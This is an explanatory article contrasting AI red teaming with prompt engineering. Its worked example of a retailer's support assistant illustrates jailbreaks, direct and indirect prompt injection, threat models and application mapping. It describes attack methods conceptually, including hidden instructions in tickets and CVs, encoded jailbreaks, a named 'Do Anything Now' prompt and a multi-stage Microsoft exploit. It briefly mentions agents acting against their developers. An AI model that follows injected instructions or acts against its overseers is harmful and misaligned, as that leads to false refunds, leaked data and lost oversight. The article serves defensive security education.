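# AI red teaming as offensive security, and how it differs from prompt engineering

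## What red teaming means and what a language-model application is made of

AI red teaming means attacking an artificial-intelligence system, with its owner's permission, to find its failures before a real adversary does. The term came to AI from computer security, which had taken it from the military. In the full form, the target is a language-model application, which consists of a large language model (software that learns from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it) and the software, data, tools and permissions around it. In a narrower form, model-only testing, testers send text to the model and examine what comes back. Because both forms involve writing text for a model, people often mistake red teaming for a branch of prompt engineering, which is the craft of writing and refining a model's inputs so that it does a wanted task well.

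### From war games to computer networks

The term dates from the 1960s, when the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran Cold War simulations for the US military. A red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. The colours may be older. AVID's *Red Teaming is a Critical Thinking Exercise* traces them to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. The CyberWire, a cybersecurity news outlet, gives much the same account. *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (Al-Azzawi, Doan and colleagues, 2025) points instead to the standard symbols on NATO and US military maps, which show hostile units in red.

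According to The CyberWire, computing adopted the idea in the 1960s and 1970s as penetration testing on mainframes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary now defines a *red team* as a group authorised to imitate a potential adversary's attack on an enterprise's security posture, meaning the overall state of its defences. The group aims to improve those defences by showing what a successful attack would do and what works for the blue team, the people who defend the organisation. In NIST's *red team exercise* entry, the target is the organisation's missions and business processes, so a red team may go through people as well as software, for example by talking its way past a receptionist or sending a deceptive email. The defenders usually get no warning, since the exercise partly measures their ability to notice an attack.

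A penetration test has a narrower scope. NIST's *penetration testing* entry collects seven definitions from different standards, and the most common idea among them is that assessors try to get round a system's security features, typically under specific constraints. In one of the seven, the testers have the design documents and source code, which an outside attacker would rarely have. The Cyber Scheme, a British body for security testers, drew up its *Red Team Definition* with industry partners. It describes a penetration test as one where the client sets the scope and the testers exploit the weaknesses they find, or at least prove them real. The Cyber Scheme classes running automated tools and interpreting the results as a vulnerability assessment (a vulnerability scan, in everyday speech), whatever the seller calls it.

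A scan of an online shop might find that the web server runs an outdated program with a known flaw. A penetration tester would use that flaw to reach the customer database and document the route. A red team with the goal of stealing customer records might ignore the server, trick an employee out of a password, and see how long the security staff take to notice. Buyers tend to assume that red teaming is better, and The Cyber Scheme wrote its definitions partly because clients who believed this were ordering tests they did not need.

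### How the meaning shifted to prompting

In August 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON held a public competition called Generative AI Red Team, co-hosted by the White House. Thousands of attendees signed up to test eight language models from several companies. The challenges included getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem and to expose a fake credit card number. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out afterwards that this kind of red teaming might involve no hacking. It cited experts who thought that attacking a model through prompts was more like stress-testing software than an intrusion. CSET also saw more emphasis on safety, which it defined as reducing harm from misuse or malfunction, than on security, the defence of systems against malicious actors.

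Some companies' red teaming already had a broader scope than the competition's. According to CSET's summary, Google's account of its red team covered theft of the model itself and backdoor attacks, in which an attacker manipulates a model so that a trigger word causes a chosen behaviour. NVIDIA's approach covered the whole development pipeline.

CSET returned to DEF CON a year later to see whether a consensus had formed. The 2024 event was more procedural. Participants tested a single model against its model card, the document in which a developer describes how a model and its guardrails should behave, and had to show that an input was statistically likely to produce a bad output. CSET (2024) concluded that "AI red-teaming" had "widely become shorthand" for adversarial testing by prompts, but judged that most attendees with a security background would still take "red-teaming" to mean network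 hacking and infiltration. CSET treated these as two distinct tests that need different environments and expertise and cannot replace each other.

That finding rests on presentations and conversations at one conference, so it shows a change in usage but doesn't measure it. CSET held a workshop in December 2024 with people from academia, government and industry, and had similar findings. CSET (2025) reported that most exercises examined a model in isolation from the system around it, although an application may exchange data with a search engine or a weather service and fail while doing so. CSET also found that people used "red-teaming" interchangeably with "capability elicitation", which means testing a system to learn what it can do.

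Official definitions loosened as well. NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines red teaming in the AI context as a structured effort, "often adopting adversarial methods", to find flaws and vulnerabilities, including undesirable behaviour and risks from misuse. Unlike NIST's older glossary entry, this definition makes imitating an adversary optional and leaves out the blue team. A US executive order of 2023 used similar wording and added that the work often takes place in a controlled environment, in collaboration with the developers. *When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater*, an essay by a practitioner who built such tests at the company Giskard, describes that arrangement as closer to a penetration test. It likens running a ready-made set of adversarial prompts to running a vulnerability scanner, a useful, low-effort first step that involves little thought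 about the particular system. The comparison fits The Cyber Scheme's rule about automated tools, and it suggests that some of what companies sell as AI red teaming would not even count as a penetration test elsewhere in security.

Both senses were in use in the autumn of 2026. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported on a public contest with $300,000 in prize money for tactics that jailbreak leading companies' models. In the same month, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, issued the much broader *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026). It covers models, applications and AI agents in eight phases, including reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, persistence and remediation. These terms come largely from network intrusion. Security and AI practitioners still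 dispute which field red teaming belongs to.

"AI red teaming" is also ambiguous because, as Al-Azzawi and colleagues note, it can mean testing AI systems for weaknesses or using AI to attack other things. Their review covers the second meaning, including neural networks that guess passwords or generate web addresses for phishing. A password-guessing network tests a login page, so its results aren't evidence about the safety of any AI system. Both meanings apply when testers use one language model to write attacks on another, but this counts as testing AI because the target is an AI system.

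### The parts of an application

In an invented example, a retailer's support staff use an AI assistant. A staff member gives it a ticket, which is a customer's written question or complaint. The assistant reads the ticket, searches the company's internal documents for the relevant policy, drafts a reply and, if the policy allows it, issues a refund.

The model at the centre of the application takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), predicts a likely next token, and repeats this until the response is complete. The retailer almost certainly did not train it. NIST describes a common arrangement in which a small number of general-purpose models support a wide range of applications, and separate organisations often handle the data, the training and the final product. The retailer's developers therefore control most of the application but little of the model.

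They steer the model mainly through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the software places before the user's text. In the example, it would set out the refund rules and the tone of replies. The conversation history comes next. A typical model keeps no memory between calls, so the software resends the earlier messages each time.

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation to supply facts that the model never learned. A separate search system finds passages relevant to the request and adds them to the model's input, so developers can update the application's information without retraining the model. Tools let the application act. For example, the model cannot move money, but it can write a refund request in a format that the surrounding software recognises, and the software then calls the payment system. When the software feeds each result back to the model and lets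 it choose the next step, the application is an agent. The more steps an agent takes, the more outside text enters its input.

Filters check what goes into the model and what comes out. Some are simple rules, and others are models that classify text as acceptable or harmful. The tools use ordinary accounts, whose permissions determine how much damage a bad request can do.

| Part | In the support assistant | Who controls it |
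|---|---|---|
| Model | A general-purpose model, rented by the call | An AI company |
| System prompt | Refund rules, tone, descriptions of the tools | The retailer's developers |
| Conversation history | The staff member's requests and the assistant's replies | The staff member and, through its outputs, the model |
| Retrieved documents | Policies, product notes, records of past cases | Employees, and any outsider whose words end up in a record |
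| Tools | Ticket reader, document search, refund function | Developers write the code; the model's output fills in the details |
| Filters | Checks on incoming tickets and outgoing replies | The retailer or a supplier |
| Accounts and permissions | A service account that can read documents and pay refunds | The retailer's administrators |

The ticket could fit in more than one row because it arrives through a tool but is written by a customer, whom the retailer has no reason to trust. It still ends up in the same input as the refund rules.

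### Instructions and data in one stream

When the staff member asks for help with a ticket, the software joins the system prompt, history, request, ticket and policy documents into one long sequence of tokens and sends it to the model. Developers train models to give some parts more weight than others, and labels may mark where one part ends and the next begins, but the labels are also tokens in the same sequence.

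NIST identifies this lack of separate channels for data and instructions as the flaw underlying many security vulnerabilities in language-model applications. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that there are no data or instructions inside the model, and "there is only ever 'next token'". If a sentence in a ticket is phrased as an order, the model uses it as it uses any other text, to predict what follows.

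Security people know a related problem called SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a web form field meant for something else, such as a surname. A carelessly written program pastes the fragment into its own query, and the database executes it. NIST calls the two flaws similar. David C agrees that they look alike on the surface but thinks the comparison is a dangerous guide to defence, because a database can enforce the separation between query and data, which current language models cannot do.

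### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce output that its safety training or filters should prevent. The attacker is normally the person using the model, who might present a forbidden request as role-play or put it in an encoding that the safety training did not cover.

Prompt injection is untrusted text that a model treats as instructions, against the wishes of the developer or user. The software developer Simon Willison named it in September 2022. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, Willison (2025) says that he did not discover the attack and that he named it after SQL injection because both come from joining trusted and untrusted text. People who had never heard of SQL injection assumed the term meant "injecting a bad prompt into a chatbot", which is roughly a jailbreak.

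Prompt injection is direct when the injected text comes from the user, and indirect when it comes from a document, email or web page that the model reads. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system. NIST distinguishes the two types by what the attacker controls. A direct attacker must be able to query the model, while an indirect attacker only needs to be able to alter something the model will later take in. The user is often the victim of an indirect attack.

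The support assistant is vulnerable to all of these attacks. A staff member who gets it to write abuse that the model's maker trained it to refuse has jailbroken it. If the same person types text that overrides the retailer's refund rules, that is direct prompt injection. The model may break none of its maker's restrictions, since requesting a refund is harmless in itself. A customer who puts such text in a ticket, which the staff member unknowingly passes to the assistant, has carried out an indirect injection. If the retailer let customers talk to the assistant themselves, the customer would be the user and the same text would be a direct injection.

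Willison insists on the distinction for a practical reason. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) observes that developers who equate prompt injection with jailbreaking tend to dismiss it, because a model that embarrasses its maker with a dangerous recipe looks like the maker's problem. But prompt injection can also lead to a stolen customer record or a false refund, which is the application owner's problem. NIST's list of attackers' goals separates the two in a similar way. It includes three goals long familiar in security, which are disrupting a system's availability, corrupting its integrity and compromising privacy. For generative AI, NIST adds a fourth, "misuse enablement", which means getting round the owner's restrictions on use. Most jailbreaks belong in this fourth category, while indirect injection mainly serves the first three goals.

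Not every authority separates jailbreaking from prompt injection. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, complained that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy classed jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. The 2025 edition instead lists jailbreaks alongside direct prompt injection, under direct prompting attacks. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that OWASP's 2025 top ten risks and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, both still treat jailbreaking as a form of injection.

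That makes some sense, since both attacks work through crafted input and one piece of text can be both. But a jailbreak is defined by the restriction it defeats, and an injection by whose words the model follows. The breadth of the category affects how rankings should be read. OWASP ranked prompt injection first again in August 2026, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reported relatively few recorded incidents.

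## How the aims of prompt engineering and red teaming differ

A prompt engineer tries to improve what an assistant does for its usual users, while a red teamer looks for the case that an adversary would choose. Their work can look the same because jailbreaks and prompt injections consist of text, as do the prompts that make an application useful.

### What prompt engineers do

*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey that drew on 1,565 papers, dates the term "prompt engineering" to about 2021 and notes that researchers were doing the work before it had a name. It defines prompt engineering as the iterative process of developing a prompt. The engineer runs the prompt on a set of inputs, evaluates the outputs, changes the prompt and runs it again. The prompt is usually a template, with gaps that software fills in each time. In the retailer's support assistant, one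 gap would hold the customer's ticket.

The core of most prompts is a directive, which states the task. The engineer may add examples of the task done well, background information, a role for the model to adopt, and instructions on format and style. The survey lists 58 text-based techniques for doing this.

Schulhoff and colleagues also used a prompt in the survey itself, to have GPT-4 sort papers into relevant and irrelevant. They checked its choices against 100 papers that people had already sorted. Of the papers it accepted, 89% were relevant, and it found 75% of the relevant ones. Missing a quarter of the relevant papers is acceptable in a literature survey, partly because nobody writes papers to evade the filter.

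More recent accounts describe much the same routine. The software testers in *Software Testing with Large Language Models* (2025), an interview study, start by stating their objective clearly and then refine the prompt. One tester kept adding information because the first descriptions of a product's features did not produce the expected test cases. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, warns that a fully specified prompt can take significant time to write. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), which is about growing the test set along with the prompt, drew partly on interviews with five practitioners about how their teams discover, diagnose and address failures. Their projects ranged from banking chatbots to call-centre tools. So prompt engineers look for failures too, but mostly those that a cooperative user would run into.

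Prompt engineers also have to consider attackers. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a course text, lists five questions that separate a professionally engineered prompt from a hacky one: whether it works reliably across different inputs and models, whether other practitioners can understand and modify it, whether it is safe from adversarial attacks and unintended behaviour, whether it uses tokens efficiently, and whether its developers can improve it systematically. A prompt engineer has to balance security against the other four concerns, which a red teamer can leave to someone else.

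In their usual forms, the two activities compare like this:

| | Prompt engineering | AI red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make the application do its task well on the inputs it normally gets | Find harm that an adversary could cause, and the route to it |
| Assumed user | Someone who wants the task done, perhaps clumsily | Someone who gains when the application fails, including outsiders whose text it reads |
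| Object tested | The prompt, with a particular model and data | The whole application, including its tools, accounts and filters |
| Measure of success | The share of typical cases handled well, along with cost and speed | Whether an attack reaches a stated harmful goal, and how reliably |
| Access | Normally full control of the prompt and examples | Whatever the owner agrees to, from a customer's login to the source code |
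| Output | A better prompt and the tests behind it | A report of attack paths, with evidence that lets the owner fix them |
| Duty to the owner | Deliver something that works and keep it working | Attack only with permission and within agreed limits, protect any data reached, report what was found |

In practice, the distinctions in some of these rows are less clear. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report that Microsoft's AI Red Team imitates ordinary users as well as attackers. In one exercise, team members played people in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it by accident than when someone works to extract it. The distinction in the output row is clearer at Microsoft, where the red team only identifies risks and the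 product teams develop the fixes.

### The support assistant, worked twice

Suppose the retailer asks a prompt engineer to improve the assistant's replies. The engineer collects 200 past tickets along with the replies that experienced staff sent, runs the assistant on them and finds 160 of its drafts acceptable. In the other 40, the assistant repeatedly applies the ordinary 30-day return limit to faulty goods, which have a longer one, and puts apologies before the decision. The engineer adds the rule about faulty goods to the system prompt, includes two good replies as examples and asks for the decision in the first sentence. On the next run, 184 of the 200 drafts are acceptable. A second batch of tickets, which the engineer had set aside, gives a similar result, and the retailer is satisfied.

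A red teamer testing the same assistant first asks who could gain by misusing it. A customer might want a refund for a parcel that arrived safely, or a fraudster might have someone else's order number. A dishonest employee might steer refunds to a friend. Someone else might want another customer's address, which could be in the past case records that the assistant searches.

For each of these people, the red teamer works out what would stop them. This means finding out whether the refund function checks that the order belongs to the person who wrote the ticket or pays out on any order number the model fills in, whether the document search can return a stranger's case, and whether a human approves large refunds. Answering some of these questions requires a carefully written ticket, but others can be answered faster by reading the developers' code or asking an administrator what the service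 account can do.

The prompt engineer's 200 tickets are little help here. Customers wrote them to human staff before there was an assistant to manipulate, so they probably contain few attacks designed for one. The pass rate could stay at 92% while a single ticket nobody had thought of triggers a false refund, and an attacker who finds that ticket can send it again. The fix may also lie outside the prompt. If the refund function rejects any order that does not belong to the ticket's author, clever wording will not get a fraudster a refund on someone else's order. A stricter system prompt can't guarantee this, because the model processes it as more text.

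Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, ran an experiment at IBM that is close to this example. They used an existing benchmark in which a language model plays a customer and an AI agent has to serve that customer within company policy. From its 50 airline tasks, they kept the 20 in which the customer's request would break the rules, such as cancelling a ticket that allows no cancellation, and ran each one four times. An agent built on GPT-4o carried out the forbidden action in 42.5% of runs when the simulated customer pursued the request without any strategy, and in 70% when the customer was CRAFT, a group of cooperating models that studied the policy and planned a deception around it.

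The researchers also had to change what counted as a failure. The original benchmark compares the agent's actions with the correct ones, so an agent that tries to cancel a flight and gets the details wrong loses marks. In security terms, that failed cancellation is harmless because the attacker did not get what they wanted. A prompt engineer's score therefore can't be used as a security score, even on identical conversations.

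GPT-4o dates from 2024, and 20 tasks is a small set, so the percentages are a poor guide to any current product. They also depended heavily on the setting. In a retail version, where the researchers added a rule that the agent must authenticate customers before sensitive actions, the same attacker and agent produced a violation in only 2.5% of runs. The more informative result is that the agent looked safer with the naive customer than with the strategic one in both settings.

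In *FraudBench*, a newer benchmark, Pai and Xian (2026) propose one measure for resisting fraudulent callers and another for serving legitimate ones without needless refusals. The benchmark tests banking agents that can move money and change account details, and that have to follow 698 internal policy documents. Pai and Xian have so far reported only the fraud results, in which four agents resisted between 49.5% and 64.5% of 107 attack scenarios. These results are preliminary and come from a small company, with one trial per scenario and a language model as the judge. Because the test included no legitimate callers, the results don't show whether the more resistant agents would also turn honest customers away.

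The two aims sometimes support each other. When Pai and Xian gave one agent the policy documents relevant to each case, it resisted 64.5% of the attacks, but when it had to find the documents itself, it resisted 51%. A prompt engineer who improves document search just to get more accurate answers might therefore also make the agent more resistant to attack. At other times the aims conflict. While testing Microsoft's Phi-3 models, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the larger ones were generally better at following instructions, which makes a model more helpful but may also make it easier to jailbreak.

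### The case that red teaming is clever prompting

Much academic research on attacking machine learning has relied on gradients, which show how a model's output would change with each small change to its input. An attacker uses them to choose the most useful changes, and repeats the process until the model makes the desired mistake. Calculating gradients typically requires full access to the model. If real attacks depended on gradients, red teaming would be closer to applied mathematics than to writing.

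Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for such attacks outside the laboratory. They found no evidence of an incident involving gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages. In July 2022 alone, the company's detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 pages, which human experts had to sort. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined 100 evasive pages by hand and tried to infer what each phisher had done.

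The phishing pages used crude tricks, of a kind that Apruzzese and colleagues point out has been around for decades. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) reprint the counts in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* The style of the company name played a part on 25 pages, a blurry logo on 23 and cropping on 20. Thirteen pages had no visual logo, and 11 had a stretched one. The full list adds up to 147, so some pages must have combined tricks.

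That is decent evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that real attackers use only simple methods. The researchers had to guess at the strategies because nobody could ask the phishers, and Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot prove whether real attackers compute gradients. The sample may also have excluded successful gradient attacks. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector that flags a page if it is confident that the page imitates a known brand, passes it as benign if its confidence is low, and queues it for an analyst only if the score falls in between. If the detector in the earlier study worked similarly, it would have passed a completely successful gradient attack as benign, and the page would never have reached the pile that the researchers sampled.

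A 2021 contest offers separate evidence about how attackers work. Teams competed to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winners used 320 queries and were the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 but submitted first. An attacker in a hurry might have done better with the third-placed team's method.

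Bullwinkel and colleagues on Microsoft's red team similarly report that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones against language models, and sometimes better. They add that hand-written jailbreaks circulate on online forums much more widely than the strings of characters that gradient methods produce. Their slogan is "real attackers don't compute gradients, they prompt engineer", which they credit to Apruzzese and colleagues. However, neither the title nor the abstract of that earlier paper mentions prompts, and its case studies concern phishing and spam detection. For language models, the claim rests on Microsoft's own experience of more than 80 operations by October 2024, rather than on a controlled comparison of the two methods.

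Dreadnode's *Understanding Prompt engineering*, a guide to a set of practice challenges, teaches prompting as a red-team skill. It tells beginners to learn how models respond to different prompting strategies before they attempt more complex jailbreaks.

### Prompting as one technique among several

Writing text is clearly a large part of attacking a language model, but Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft argue that red teams should attack the whole system. In the same lesson, they play down gradient methods, partly because the model is usually only one component and the most effective attacks often combine tactics against several weaknesses. That reasoning applies equally to a red team that only writes prompts.

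In one of their operations, the team first used prompt injections in a language rare in training data to learn which internal functions the application had. It then used an indirect injection to make the model generate a script that called those functions. Finally, it executed the script and extracted private user data. The team wrote the injections by hand, but it also had to recognise that the functions were worth finding and that the application would run the code. Another operation, against a video-processing application with an outdated component, needed no prompt. The attack was a malicious video file that could have given an intruder access to internal resources.

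The same held for older kinds of machine learning. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as having four layers that mixed machine learning with other techniques, and a spammer had to get past them all. Phishing pages must also fool a person after they get past the software. In a study with 470 participants, Yuan and colleagues found that adding typos to a page could beat a detector but made people more likely to notice that something was wrong. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) observe that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice the models are part of larger pipelines.

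Even when every attack takes place through conversation, knowing the target can matter more than knowing famous jailbreak prompts. In the airline tests, Nakash and colleagues also tried one of these prompts, "Do Anything Now", which succeeded in 35% of runs, no better than the customer with no strategy. CRAFT succeeded in 70% by looking for parts of the airline's policy that a dishonest customer could exploit. Without that analysis, its success rate fell to 55%.

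Pai and Xian's banking tests show something similar. Each of the four agents withstood six to eight of nine prompt-injection scenarios, but only one or two of nine money-mule scenarios, in which criminals try to move illicit funds through someone's account. A caller in such a scheme can make requests that look ordinary individually. Designing that test takes some knowledge of how fraud works, and a collection of jailbreaks would be little use.

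### What an attacker does and doesn't need to know

Prompting skill also matters in red teaming, because an attacker who knows an assistant's refund rules still has to get the assistant to break them. Microsoft's three-stage operation depended on hand-written injections from the start. In the airline tests, Nakash and colleagues found that removing the module that planned the deception cut CRAFT's success to 46.6%, a bigger loss than removing the policy analysis caused.

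People can attack an AI system without using the mathematics of machine learning, although those outside the field sometimes assume otherwise. Most commercial systems don't give outsiders the access that gradient methods require. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about software that detects network intrusions, since a real attacker cannot see the detector's gradients and the system is not meant to answer outsiders' queries. The paper describes simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as the more practical threat.

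Gradients are still useful in red teaming. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a gradient-guided attack on a malware detector in commercial use. The paper acknowledges that a real adversary might not compute gradients, and assumes that such an adversary would run much the same search with random changes. Gradients make the search more efficient by showing where a change matters most, but on that assumption a patient attacker can do without them. A red teamer whose client hands over the model itself may well want to use them, if only to learn how bad the worst case is.

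Everyday testing relies more on knowing how models behave. For instance, larger models can often read text in encodings such as base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols, so a tester might try encoded jailbreaks on them. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a smaller model may not understand the encoding, in which case trying the attack would probably waste the tester's time.

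## How testers scope an engagement and map the application

By the time an AI red-teamer types the first prompt into a chatbot, they have already chosen a target, a hypothetical attacker and a definition of success, perhaps without noticing. Professional testers first agree on these with the application's owner in writing, then learn how the application's parts fit together. Much of this work is reading documents and asking questions, and it determines which attacks are worth trying.

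### Permission and rules of engagement

Attacking a computer system without permission is illegal in many countries, so testers need authorisation from someone entitled to give it. They record it in the rules of engagement. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, describes these rules as an agreement between the testers and the host organisation on scope, threat model, conduct and legal questions. The two sides also agree on red lines that prevent accidental losses, and on when the testers may publish what they find.

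For the retailer's support assistant, the rules might give the testers a staff login and a dozen invented customers with invented orders. Refunds would go to a test copy of the payment system. The testers could read only enough of the past case records to prove they had access. They would also have a phone number to call if the assistant started paying real people. The rules would state whether the support staff know about the test.

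The retailer can only authorize testing of what it controls. An AI company runs the model, other businesses use the same service, and the payment system may belong to someone else. Sinha and colleagues note that leading AI providers' usage policies often don't protect good-faith security research. A tester with the retailer's signed permission might therefore still break the AI company's terms, and it is better to find this out while drafting the rules than halfway through the test.

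Sinha and colleagues propose dividing the duties between the host and the red team. The host defines the scope, the adversaries that matter most and the evidence it wants back, such as a report or a demonstration. It also grants reasonable legal protection. A host that only asks the testers to "see if you can break it" has skipped most of these duties. The red team uses its experience to help set the rules, then puts the host's goals first and stays within the agreed bounds. Both sides agree in advance who will tell any other affected companies about a flaw.

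Some preparation is specific to AI. Sinha and colleagues advise testers to estimate, before the engagement, how valuable each AI component is to the organisation and how likely someone is to attack it. If the engagement covers psychological harm or help with building weapons, they recommend consulting psychologists, chemists or virologists, since a security tester can't judge such output alone. Reading disturbing material can also harm the testers, so the plan should limit their exposure and provide support afterwards. The retailer could probably skip most of these steps, but the maker of a companion chatbot would need them.

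### The threat model

A threat model describes who might attack, with what access and resources, and for what gain. To explain why threat models matter, CSET compares an AI test to a test of a bank. Lockpicks may be essential for testing the building, but they could ruin an attempt to talk one's way in if an employee notices them and becomes suspicious. If the testers' tools and methods don't match the bank's real priorities, the bank may come away with a false sense of security.

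Conventional red teams try to model the goals, resources and habits of particular kinds of attacker. Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teams often fail to do this. Some look only at the model, and others invent attackers without evidence that they exist. A common mistake is to ignore easier routes to the same end. For example, critics of jailbreak research have objected that a web search would sometimes find the content the researchers worked to extract.

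The same objection applies to refund fraud. A customer can already lie to staff that a parcel never arrived, and they may believe it. The assistant increases the risk only if it is easier to fool than the staff, or if the same trick works on it hundreds of times.

Sinha and colleagues want threat models to be as specific as possible. They suggest building attacker profiles from threat intelligence (information about what real attackers do) and records of how people use the system, and updating them often. The retailer's own fraud records would be a good start. If they show that most false claims come from ordinary customers and a few from employees, one profile might describe a customer with no technical training and an evening to spend, who wants up to £200 for a parcel that arrived safely. This person can send as many tickets as they like, but sees only the final reply, perhaps a day later.

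This customer doesn't see the model's responses immediately, so they can't use an attack that needs twenty quick exchanges, even if it works well from the testers' staff login. A dishonest employee could use it, since employees see each response immediately, but the retailer's logs would record the employee's name. If the testers report the attack without saying whether a customer or an employee could carry it out, the retailer can't tell how much to worry.

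Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work*, a consultancy's guide, also warns against using the same threat model for every system. A support assistant and a drug discovery program can both run on generative AI but face different risks. Sometimes the threat model also has to include the AI system itself as an adversary. Sinha and colleagues mention agents that act against their developers' intentions, which is an unusual case in security. They think the closest parallel is the insider threat, which is harm by someone with legitimate access.

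### Starting from the impact

Microsoft's AI Red Team has published the scheme it uses to describe attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues developed it through their work at Microsoft, which covered over 80 operations on more than 100 products from 2021 to October 2024. They sort the products into models, which typically run on a cloud service that other software can call, and systems, which build models into copilots (AI assistants inside other software), plugins and other applications. In 2021 the team worked mainly on application security. It has since spent more of its effort on harmful content, though it still tests for stolen data, leaked credentials and attackers running their own code.

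The scheme has five parts. The System is the model or application under test. The Actor is the person the testers imitate, who may be a criminal or an ordinary user. The third part is tactics, techniques and procedures, a standard phrase in security. A tactic is a broad stage of an attack, such as reconnaissance; a technique is a method, such as a jailbreak; and a procedure is the set of steps needed to reproduce the attack. The Weakness is the flaw that makes the attack possible, and the Impact is the harm that follows.

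Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a copilot that summarises email. A scammer (the Actor) sends a message with a hidden instruction to show the user a malicious link. The technique is indirect prompt injection, and the Weakness is the model's difficulty distinguishing the developer's instructions from a user's data. The Impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware if the user clicks it.

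Here is the scheme applied to two possible attacks on the support assistant:

| Part of the scheme | False refund | Leaked address |
|---|---|---|
| System | The assistant, its refund function and the service account that pays | The assistant, its document search and the past case records |
| Actor | A customer whose parcel arrived | Someone trying to find another customer |
| Technique | Indirect prompt injection in a ticket | A ticket that leads the search to the other customer's case |
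| Weakness | The model may follow text in the ticket, and the refund function does not check delivery records | The search uses the service account's access, which covers every customer |
| Impact | The retailer loses money, possibly many times over | A home address reaches someone who may be dangerous |

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with impact, although it comes last in the scheme. Testers first decide which harms would matter, then work backwards through the ways an adversary could cause them. To identify the harms, they ask what the system can do and where its owner uses it. Using a model to summarise patient records, for example, carries much more risk than using the same model to help people write stories.

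For the false refund, the harm occurs when the payment system receives a refund request from the service account. The refund function sends that request after running whatever checks the developers wrote. The model fills in the order number and amount, using the ticket, the staff member's request and any documents the search returned. Customers could influence those values through the tickets they write, or through past case records, which may contain their words. Other routes bypass the model. Someone who stole the service account's password could call the payment system directly, and a careless administrator could raise the refund limit.

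A tester who started from a collection of well-known jailbreaks might get the assistant to swear, which would embarrass the retailer but wouldn't cost it a refund. The tester would also have no particular reason to look at the service account's password.

Testers who work backwards from an impact may find only the harms they thought of. Bullwinkel and colleagues admit that real-world impacts are often difficult to anticipate, and Sinha and colleagues observe that AI models routinely fail in ways people did not predict, so it seems sensible to leave some time for unplanned exploration. The advice to start from the impact is plausible and matches how conventional red teams set their goals, but it rests on Microsoft's experience with its own products, and Microsoft did not run comparable tests with and without it.

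### Mapping the application

Once testers have chosen which harms to look for, they map the parts of the application that could lead to those harms. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that testers who ignore ordinary components, such as input filters, databases and cloud resources, will probably miss important vulnerabilities. An attack that works on the bare model may fail against the finished product, and two applications built on the same model can be vulnerable to very different attacks.

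Testers can begin with the inputs, asking who could have written each piece of text that reaches the model. In the support assistant, the most obvious outside text is the ticket. If the software also looks up the customer's account, the model receives delivery instructions and an account name that the customer wrote. Product notes may also quote customers' reviews.

The testers next look at the data stores and note who can write to and read from each one. Only employees can edit the refund policies, so an outsider would first have to compromise an employee's account. Past case records are more exposed, because anyone who sends a ticket contributes to them. Text that a customer plants in March could enter the model's input in June, when the assistant searches for similar cases on someone else's behalf.

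For each tool, the testers find out what input it accepts, what it checks and whether anyone can undo the result. A document search leaves nothing to undo, but a refund may be hard to recover. They also record whose permissions each action uses. An employee may be allowed to see cases from only one region, but if the assistant searches with a service account that can see them all, the employee may be able to get the rest by asking.

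Then the testers mark the trust boundaries, where data or requests pass between parts with different owners or rights. In conventional software, a program can enforce a check at each boundary, but the model's input is an exception because text from every source shares one stream. Once a ticket is in that stream, a cautious tester assumes the customer might have influenced everything the model writes afterwards. The first place where the retailer can reliably stop a false refund is therefore the boundary between the model's output and the refund function. OWASP follows the same reasoning. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what the model may do and what its outputs can reach.

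A map shows combinations that testing each part separately would miss. Sinha and colleagues note that individually secure components can form a vulnerable system, and that proper controls can make a system secure even when its components are insecure. In the retailer's case, searching past records and drafting a reply are each harmless alone, but an application that does both could put one customer's address into another customer's email.

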